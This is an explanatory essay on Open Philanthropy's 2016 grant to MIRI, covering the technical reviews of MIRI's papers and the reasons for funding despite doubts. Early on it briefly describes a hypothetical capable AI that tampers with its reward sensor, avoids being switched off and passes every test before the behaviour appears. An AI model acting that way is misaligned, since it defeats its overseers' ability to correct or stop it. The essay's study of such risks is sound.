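# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

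## The funder, the recipient and the state of AI-risk funding in 2016

In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a San Francisco grantmaker, awarded $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical research on how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The grant was one year of general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September as the largest grant it had received to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, gave a third of the yearly sum it had considered, and published a long write-up explaining its decision.

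Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The August date comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* grant record. The write-up was long because Open Philanthropy and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and because Open Philanthropy expected donors to want a frank opinion.

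The write-up carries no byline. Open Philanthropy states on the page that the grant's investigators reviewed the text but did not write it, and that "we" mainly refers to the opinions of three people: Nick Beckstead, the program officer for scientific research, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, who did much of the investigation's work on MIRI's research agenda; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. The page is not Karnofsky's personal verdict, though his long public history with MIRI could make it look like one. MIRI's staff also read the page before publication.

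### MIRI up to 2016

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. For several years, according to Open Philanthropy, the institute mostly described AI safety problems to other people. It wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit.

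Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to give up its own name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It became MIRI the following month (MIRI 2013). *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published that April, reported that the organisation had gone from three activities to one, research, after the Summit was acquired and a separate group took over the rationality training courses. MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into what it called "Friendly AI math". The research that Open Philanthropy examined in 2016 was therefore the product of about three years of full-time work by a small team.

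On 4 May 2016, MIRI announced in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI, 2016) that three people, half of its researchers, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a second research agenda. In the older agenda, MIRI took no view on whether human-level AI would resemble present-day machine learning. In the new one, it started from the assumption that it would, and listed eight problems that would then arise. One is how to get a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days, and scenes without tanks only on sunny days, to recognize that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous and ask its operators. Another is how to get a system that has studied 100 burritos to make more of them without making tiny ones because those are cheap. MIRI expected this work to be better suited to collaboration with machine learning researchers than its work on logic and game theory.

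By late July, MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between the two agendas (*New paper*, 2016). In the same announcement, it promised news of a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", a topic from the older agenda.

### The problems MIRI works on

Both agendas address the value alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system pursue what people actually want. Karnofsky illustrated this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his May 2016 post on Open Philanthropy's plans. A reinforcement learning system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward, which in an Atari game is the score. A much more capable system of this kind, acting in the real world, could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set the reading permanently to the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its designers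 set. The behaviour might not appear until the system was sophisticated enough to find it, so the system could pass every test beforehand.

In its older agenda, Agent Foundations, MIRI approaches the problem by studying mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They found most of the tractable questions in the first, which MIRI calls highly reliable agent design. All the papers that Open Philanthropy later reviewed were in that area.

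Soares and Fallenstein motivated their argument with the story of a search algorithm told to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers, which nobody had thought to rule out. They concluded that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, and that people also need a formal account of the problem the system is solving. They compared the situation to chess, where Claude Shannon's idealised description of the game as a tree of moves came before practical programs. They conceded that application has often preceded theory in other fields, but argued that certain theoretical insights have to come first when lives are at stake.

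Much of the reviewed work concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth is settled by logic but takes too much computation to work out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit and knows no shortcut for guessing it should give this claim a probability of about 1/10.

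Standard probability theory rules out the answer of 1/10. Call the claim φ. Whenever A implies B, the theory requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in logic anything implies a truth. Since 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1, φ must also have probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. The theory has these results because it describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of everything they know.

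The breakthrough MIRI had promised in July was a way round this called logical induction. It was still unpublished when Open Philanthropy made its decision. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and a reasoner who gives it a probability of 50% must buy or sell that share at 50 cents. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n. A trader could make unlimited profits by selling these shares, so a logical inductor's price has to settle near 10 cents.

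The remaining paper concerned reflective reasoning, or how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, including those of a smarter successor it might build. This is difficult because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that trusts only proofs therefore cannot confirm that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable.

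This work was far removed from neural networks, and in comments on the reviews MIRI granted that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based". The argument for studying logic anyway was that any general AI will have to act on conclusions it lacks the time to deduce, and that logic allows this difficulty to be stated exactly. The argument also depends on the claim that understanding the difficulty in an idealised reasoner would help make a real system safer, and Open Philanthropy's advisors were mostly unconvinced of that.

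### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years earlier, Karnofsky had advised donors not to give to the institute. In May 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, he posted a critique on LessWrong, where he expected to reach everyone who cared about the question. He thought that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating.

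Karnofsky's most distinctive argument rested on a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps works as a tool, because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought a general AI could as well, and he complained that the institute had simply assumed it would be an agent. Worse, in his view, the institute seemed to be preparing to launch one. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people with relevant experience had checked the argument that an all-powerful agent's goals were safe.

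Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that getting the mathematics of a "tool" right is not much easier than getting an agent's right, even if the word sounds safer. Another commenter argued that driving directions are harmless, but most of the benefit of a very capable tool would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding them, so the human deciding whether to act would not be much of a safeguard. The second reply is stronger because the commenter accepts Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents and still identifies a danger.

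The other half of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky saw no impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and he guessed from their talks that they disagreed. He also brought up the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He said better endorsements and better achievements were among the things that would change his mind. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded most of the organisational complaints and listed reforms already under way.

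Karnofsky's view changed because he came to interpret the missing endorsements differently. On 6 September 2016, the day of MIRI's announcement, he summarised how far he had moved in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and he set out the steps in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any subject this important would have experts somewhere. Since those experts were not endorsing MIRI, he reasoned that they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. The tool–agent distinction was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

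If that was right, a clear public statement of MIRI's case ought to have drawn them out. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and found its message very close to MIRI's. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool–agent argument. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Reports from it persuaded him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

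He had also learned more about machine learning. He thought reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it hard to see why a system did what it did, so tools would be less transparent than he had expected. He still thought the tool approach had some chance of working.

Karnofsky concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. If he was right, the silence of experts counted for little against MIRI, but that was not a reason to fund it, and a grantmaker had no obvious person to ask whether its theorems were any good. His evidence also depended partly on whom he knew. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had closer ties to effective altruists than he did, and he considered his changing social circle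 a real but relatively minor influence. In May he had listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of the whole programme.

### The strategy of May 2016

That programme rested on Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He called the 10% figure moderately robust but was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%, and he thought it quite plausible that the technology was more than a century away. Given the stakes, he considered 10% high enough to commit more senior staff time to AI risk that year than to any other cause.

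He worried about staff time rather than money, since Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could place. He would have preferred a cause with plenty of shovel-ready grants, which his staff could investigate and recommend with little work, but he saw few in AI risk. He planned to look into those few while preparing larger efforts. He also wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, and he expected that growth to have some value even if their particular research produced nothing useful. An organisation that already worked on AI risk full time and had room for more money fitted this plan well, regardless of one's opinion of its research.

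Work on AI risk had few other funders. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's three-year grant programme, but by May 2016 he was putting his effort and much of his funding into OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. The few organisations working to reduce the risks were mostly connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy had made only a few grants in the area. MIRI listed the recipients as Russell, the economist Robin Hanson and the Future of Life Institute.

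Karnofsky insisted that technical people make the technical judgments. Open Philanthropy had co-funded the Future of Life Institute's programme in 2015, but would not have done so if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose the grantees. In the spring of 2016 it asked 35 AI researchers to talk, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and had held 25 conversations by the time of his post. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question.

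To assess MIRI, Open Philanthropy needed people who knew machine learning and had also thought about the risks, and very few people fit that description. It turned to four technical advisors: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. MIRI already knew all four. When it announced its machine learning agenda that May, it thanked Christiano for helping to seed many of the initial ideas and the other three for "valuable discussion". Dewey, who would spend about 100 hours on MIRI's research for the grant, had once been a MIRI research associate.

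## What the technical review found

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five papers and results. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what one more recruit would be likely to contribute. Newer work was also less likely to involve Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of the judges.

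Two of the four technical advisors read each of the four written papers. Two external reviewers also read each paper, except for one on theorem provers, which had only one because few people had the background to assess it. That makes seven external reviews, but Open Philanthropy counted eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and did not explain the difference. The fifth item, logical induction, was not yet a paper, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard about it in person and wrote the only reviews of it.

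Nine of the reviews, five external and four by advisors, appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). External reviewers judged whether the work was sound, new and hard to do, and whether it improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Only the advisors had to judge whether it would make AI safer. Dewey's 100 hours of separate study included many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

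The reviewers had personal ties that could have biased them for or against MIRI. Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI, and only they assessed the result MIRI thought most impressive. Karnofsky (2016) disclosed in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the other three advisors were his close friends. Christiano and these three had also just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on making machine learning systems safe, so they were comparing MIRI's approach with alternatives that included their own. MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work related to the paper.

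### The theorem-prover paper

The reviewers responded most favorably to *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. It concerns software that must prove a new version of itself safe before installing it. Because of Gödel's theorem, no version can prove that an exact copy of its own reasoning is sound, so each version proves this for a slightly weaker one.

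Fallenstein and Kumar built this hierarchy inside HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use. A system's level depends on how many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets, it assumes to exist. If a statement can be proved inside the embedded copy of the logic by assuming that *n* of them exist, then the statement is true, provided that *n* + 1 exist. A system that starts at a high enough level can therefore approve a long line of successors.

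The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though how long the conceptual design would take was harder to predict. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. They also seemed to lack a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

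Both advisors respected the work but doubted that it would matter. One considered it about as promising as other AI safety research, but expected people to train AI systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were by experiment. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" because advanced systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. If theorem-proving agents were ever built, this advisor expected them to come later and to have easier ways around the limits set by Gödel's theorems, such as improving only some of their parts at a time.

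In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), replied that MIRI had tried the part-by-part approach and quickly found that it did not help. With the paper, MIRI aimed to push the people who write software-verification tools toward self-modifying programs. Soares also argued that rules of thumb approximate something, and that if the thing they approximate would fail, they probably will too. This is a fair answer to the claim that logic has nothing to do with real systems, but it leaves open whether anyone could work out which ideal a trained neural network approximates. The advisors' doubts were mostly about that practical step.

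### The papers on logical uncertainty

The reviews of the other two published papers were much less favorable. No program can compute a perfectly consistent set of probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic, so in *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues instead used a program that makes successive estimates. At stage *n*, it gives each statement a provisional probability, and these probabilities converge to a consistent set as *n* grows. The authors also required the estimates to behave well along sequences of statements in which each one implies the next.

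One external reviewer found the paper clear and its theorems apparently correct, but saw no reason to care about such sequences. The method was also hopelessly slow, because its running time grows double-exponentially. If stage *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, stage 5 needs about four billion and stage 6 about 18 quintillion. Someone who had to stop early probably couldn't tell how far the current estimate was from the final one. The reviewer had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and reacted in much the same way: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still enthusiastic about the general area.

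The second external reviewer wanted concrete examples in which this method gave a natural probability and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. The doubly exponential running time troubled him less. Existing accounts of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer could carry out even with unlimited time, so he saw a computable method as progress.

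One advisor raised a safety objection that a faster program would not fix. The advisor argued that a system that overlooks some pattern can be perfectly safe if it knows how unsure it is. A system could also meet the paper's standard while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computation, but a real system has to act before then. This advisor preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular reinforcement learning algorithm's systematic overestimates of its options. Soares also thought such work worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

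*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, considers a forecaster who predicts the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. Forecasting methods usually aim to do nearly as well as the best of a panel of experts. The paper shows that no method can always do this when the delays grow without limit. In its example, the outcomes come in ever longer runs, a coin toss fixes every outcome in a run, and the forecaster learns nothing about a run until it is over. A common method that gives more weight to experts with good records will repeatedly give the forecaster false near-certainty based on whichever side came up. The researchers then assumed that one expert always makes the best prediction the evidence allows, and gave an algorithm that eventually matches that expert.

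One external reviewer found several gaps in a lemma that supports the main theorem. At one step, for example, the proof uses a random quantity in an inequality that holds only for fixed values. The reviewer could not confirm that the theorem was valid but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. They also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when answering a question that arises from a shortage of it. The reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct argument.

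The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The longer estimate is probably fairer, since getting the proof right was evidently the hard part, but even that estimate describes a modest piece of work. An advisor added that the paper largely assumed its conclusion, because if some expert who does well on short computations also does well on long ones, it is unsurprising that a forecaster can learn to do the same.

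Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. Soares maintained that the result was less trivial than the first reviewer thought, because the obvious method fails on the coin-toss example. He agreed with nearly everything in the second review, including that the algorithm was easy to devise.

Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors* received "very mixed" reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers overall found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper a notable exception. After discussions with the advisors, it compared the five items together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better. The comparison covers only the reviewed sample,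 which favoured newcomers, and not everything MIRI had done, but it is still a poor result for work that MIRI itself had put forward.

### MIRI's case against the verdict

Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. In an email that Soares later excerpted, he described progress in AI safety as mostly a matter of getting clear about problems. For example, people used to joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch. Later, researchers posed the exact question of how to make a system indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because it taught people that there was a problem to solve. He expected that the core ideas of the techniques that eventually worked would be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs,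 and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He thought a MIRI proof that looked hard was a sign that MIRI was still confused.

On this view, saying "a graduate student could do it in two days" is hardly a criticism. But it can take years to tell important simple ideas from unimportant ones, and Yudkowsky gave an outside funder no quick way to do so.

MIRI's claim about logical induction offered something closer to a test. According to Soares, neither of the two weak papers was compelling alone. The method in *Inductive Coherence* assigns probabilities that fit known logical relationships, so claims known to exclude one another get probabilities adding up to at most 1. The method in the online-learning paper assigns probabilities that fit observed patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner considers a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Surprisingly,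 the simplest way of achieving either goal interfered with the other. Attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, which does both. One advisor had noticed the tension and called it "perhaps more interesting" than the paper under review, but was not very optimistic about it.

This reply partly answers the finding of limited progress. A reviewer who sees only half of a puzzle will underrate it, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive outside review of logical induction. The reply does much less to show that the finished theory would make an AI system safer.

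Soares had also sent Beckstead predictions before the reviews began, warning that he had not thought hard about the numbers. These were his predictions for the external reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, both unimpressed |
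| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews from externals and advisors together |

He correctly predicted the general tone and that specialists in online learning would complain about missed simplifications, but he wrongly expected no serious technical objections. He also thought Open Philanthropy had left out a stronger candidate, a game theory paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good verdict from external reviewers. Christiano had co-written an earlier paper on the same question.

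The predictions matter because MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that were true, bad reviews would be weak evidence against it. But a stranger working from the text gave the theorem-prover paper a good verdict, which Soares had thought only 10% likely. This one case cannot prove that the reviewers understood the other papers, but it suggests that an outsider with the right training could recognise good work by MIRI without first being persuaded in discussion.

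### Little progress, and little promise

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of MIRI's research could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively. Unlike the first conclusion, the second rested only on the judgment of Dewey and the advisors, without the external professors. The second conclusion was more important because better staff or supervision can fix slow progress, but neither helps if the problem being solved is irrelevant.

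The advisors agreed most firmly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, without anyone writing down the rules they reason by. MIRI's theorems describe what an ideal reasoner with enormous computing power would eventually do. The advisors saw little connection between such theorems and a trained network that has limited time to decide.

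In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility, among several scenarios, that deep learning would be enough for transformative AI, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope. He put the probability of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10%, drawing on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy later gave 2036 as the end of that period.

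Ten years on, the scenario looks much more likely. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. The drivers of progress he had identified in 2025, including the initial training of large networks and the reinforcement learning that follows, were all still working. Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Company leaders were the only group Todd found slightly too optimistic, and he suggested allowing up to three times as long as they predict. Even on that timescale, Amodei's forecast falls around 2032 at the latest. His "powerful AI" is defined differently from transformative AI, but anyone applying the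 advisors' condition today should give it far more weight than in 2016.

This does not settle the argument with MIRI, because Soares agreed that, by default, people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned. He was much more pessimistic than the advisors about making such systems safe. If he was right, reaching smarter-than-human AI through deep learning is dangerous. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first, and the last ten years are evidence against that.

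### Dewey's reasons

Open Philanthropy gave only its conclusions in the write-up and promised more detail later. Dewey supplied some of the reasoning in a 2017 essay on highly reliable agent design, giving his own views. He had repeatedly tried to write a detailed case for the research that would satisfy both MIRI and his colleagues, and had settled for a simple one. He argued that designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and that in a very capable system even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

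Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design errors could be disastrous, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to the systems people actually built. He put the chance at roughly 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming that its theory would do much more than inspire researchers. Soares replied that probability theory, which is also basic theory, helps people design and justify machine learning methods, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty could help in a similar way.

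Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers championed the work. He considered whether this was because MIRI wrote in an unfamiliar style from outside academia. He accepted that explanation for MIRI's work in decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, because a handful of philosophers who had studied it seriously vouched for it. He knew of no comparable group for highly reliable agent design. The reviewers had also described the papers accurately, so misunderstanding was a less likely reason for their verdicts. Taking this into account, he estimated a roughly 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if little other safety research took place.

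Dewey thought some of the other research under way was more promising, however. He favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed, and the system would not need to copy human judgment perfectly to know that people object to being killed. If the approach had a hidden flaw that only MIRI's theory could fix, he expected some warning from failures in earlier, weaker systems, though he granted that some failures might appear only in very capable ones. This alternative lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide funding. Several colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disputed parts of his argument before he published it, and he thought he had very likely got something wrong, though he did not know what.

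## Why Open Philanthropy gave money despite its doubts

Open Philanthropy nevertheless thought that a $500,000 grant was more appropriate than no grant, and gave five groups of reasons. Most of them do not depend on the reviewed papers being good.

### Doubt about the assessment

Open Philanthropy's first reason was that its verdict might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about the relevant questions longer than the other advisors, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Perhaps he understood the value alignment problem better and could see uses for the work that the others missed. If so, supporting MIRI could be very valuable, especially because traditional funders were less likely to pay for its research than for most other work Open Philanthropy could support.

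The premise that Christiano's optimism came from deeper understanding is weak, because it could also have come from his past work with MIRI. People who stay with a subject for years also tend to be the ones who found it promising at the start. Dewey also knew MIRI's work well but was unconvinced, so familiarity did not reliably produce confidence. Christiano was not optimistic about everything, either. In a review that Soares quoted, one advisor doubted that Gödel's theorem would cause problems for practical AI systems and cited Christiano in support.

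A more general objection is that this argument would justify funding any group that is hard to evaluate. Suppose a funder thinks a project has a 10% chance of being worth 50 times its cost and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is five times the cost, so the funder should pay. But anyone can get a result like this by claiming high enough stakes. The 10% estimate needs more support than the fact that the group is hard to evaluate. Open Philanthropy could also point to MIRI's early work on value alignment and the opinion of one well-informed advisor.

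A commenter named Gregory raised the objection in autumn 2016, under a fundraising post by MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum. He struggled to imagine a fairer review than one involving people who knew MIRI as well as Dewey and Christiano did. He wrote that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI "seem more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought the better explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research.

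Soares replied that the gap in understanding was real and partly his own fault. Dewey had asked him which specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding midway through the process, Soares discovered many miscommunications. He also thought MIRI was unusually hard to follow because its researchers' views rested on long chains of reasoning built up over more than a decade, and because they chose topics that often looked unimportant or intractable to academics and companies.

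This is a plausible account of why the discussions went badly, but all of it could also be true of a group that had chosen the wrong direction ten years earlier. Soares accepted that a cautious donor could reasonably wait for clearer successes. He expected donors to differ in how much risk they would take and how much they initially trusted MIRI's mathematical intuitions.

As a safeguard, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two to three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. That answers much of the objection, because a group that is merely obscure would eventually lose its funding. The time limit wasn't strict, though, since Open Philanthropy also allowed that new benefits "along some other dimension" might be enough for a renewal.

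Gregory bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. The favourable outside review of logical induction came from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But this argument required only some real chance that the research was very valuable, and one enthusiastic expert is decent evidence of that.

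### More researchers, and different ones

The second reason was that MIRI would increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about safe AI, generally without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI labs. Open Philanthropy admitted that nobody yet knew what safety work the labs would produce. It favored the labs because of an intuition, shared by its advisors, that safety research goes best alongside the most advanced machine learning work.

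MIRI's staff list somewhat supports the claim that it was not taking people from the labs. Only one researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on machine learning experience, so most of her colleagues were not obvious recruits for a lab. But MIRI was moving half of its researchers to a machine learning agenda, and the best recruits for that agenda would be people the labs also wanted. If MIRI expanded in that direction, this argument for funding it would weaken.

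The grant would also add few researchers if other donors gave less because of it. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy expected its money to raise MIRI's 2016 revenue from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million. But with four days left in its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had received only about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its two fundraisers in 2015. Soares was concerned that donors might be leaving MIRI to Open Philanthropy, or might think Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. Gregory suspected that the critical write-up had discouraged them. The fundraiser ended about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but donors had made up the difference by 22 December. The grant therefore probably increased what MIRI could spend, though perhaps by less than $500,000.

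Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI for being different. MIRI's researchers put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents and were pessimistic about making safety measures robust, so they might be well suited to finding how standard approaches could fail. Soares said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that fit badly into established fields, hoping that some deep problems are not especially hard, just unsuited to the usual methods. One such question is whether two different programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. Andrew Critch of MIRI showed that they can, using Löb's theorem, a result in logic that is an unusual tool for game theory.

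An unusual approach is worth funding only if it has a fair chance of working, and Dewey's 2017 essay gives mixed support for thinking that highly reliable agent design does. He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. He thought highly reliable agent design was much less useful for this than other safety research, because few AI researchers had taken it up. But other funders would probably neglect it for the same reason, so Open Philanthropy's money could make more difference if the research turned out to matter. His argument supports sustaining the research more than expanding it.

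### The chance of improvement

Open Philanthropy pointed out that MIRI's research programme was still young and that most of its researchers had joined fairly recently. MIRI thought its unpublished result was more impressive than its older work. The machine learning agenda was too new to review properly, but Open Philanthropy thought it might rate it more highly.

It was doubtful whether MIRI would be good at the new agenda. Open Philanthropy suspected that MIRI would have less of an advantage the closer its work came to ordinary machine learning. MIRI also tried to avoid problems that academics and companies were well placed to solve, so it would have to find machine learning problems that those researchers were likely to neglect. But Taylor explained in the forum discussion that the agenda was meant for a pessimistic scenario, in which general AI might arrive soon and use methods no more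 principled than deep learning. This was close to the scenario in which the advisors considered Agent Foundations least useful, so the new agenda at least addressed their main objection.

Hope about logical induction was better founded. Garrabrant, whom MIRI had hired since August 2015, was the first author of both papers that the external reviewers disliked and of the logical induction paper that MIRI released that autumn. Anyone who judged him on the first two would have underrated him. Still, almost any young organisation can argue that its newest people will improve. That argument is a good reason to review the organisation again soon, but a weaker reason to fund it in the meantime.

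### Credit for past work

The fourth reason was that MIRI had described the value alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy knew of in-depth public writing by MIRI on the problem from as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were paying it much attention at the time. Others had discussed the dangers of advanced AI before MIRI, but MIRI generally wrote at more length about specific problems. The advisors and the people deciding on the grant broadly agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of this early work.

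One can justify the grant as a reward for past work without judging MIRI's theorems. MIRI had done something valuable when few people would pay for it, and rewarding that later still encourages others to attempt such work. But general support would mostly fund new research, and the advisors doubted MIRI's research.

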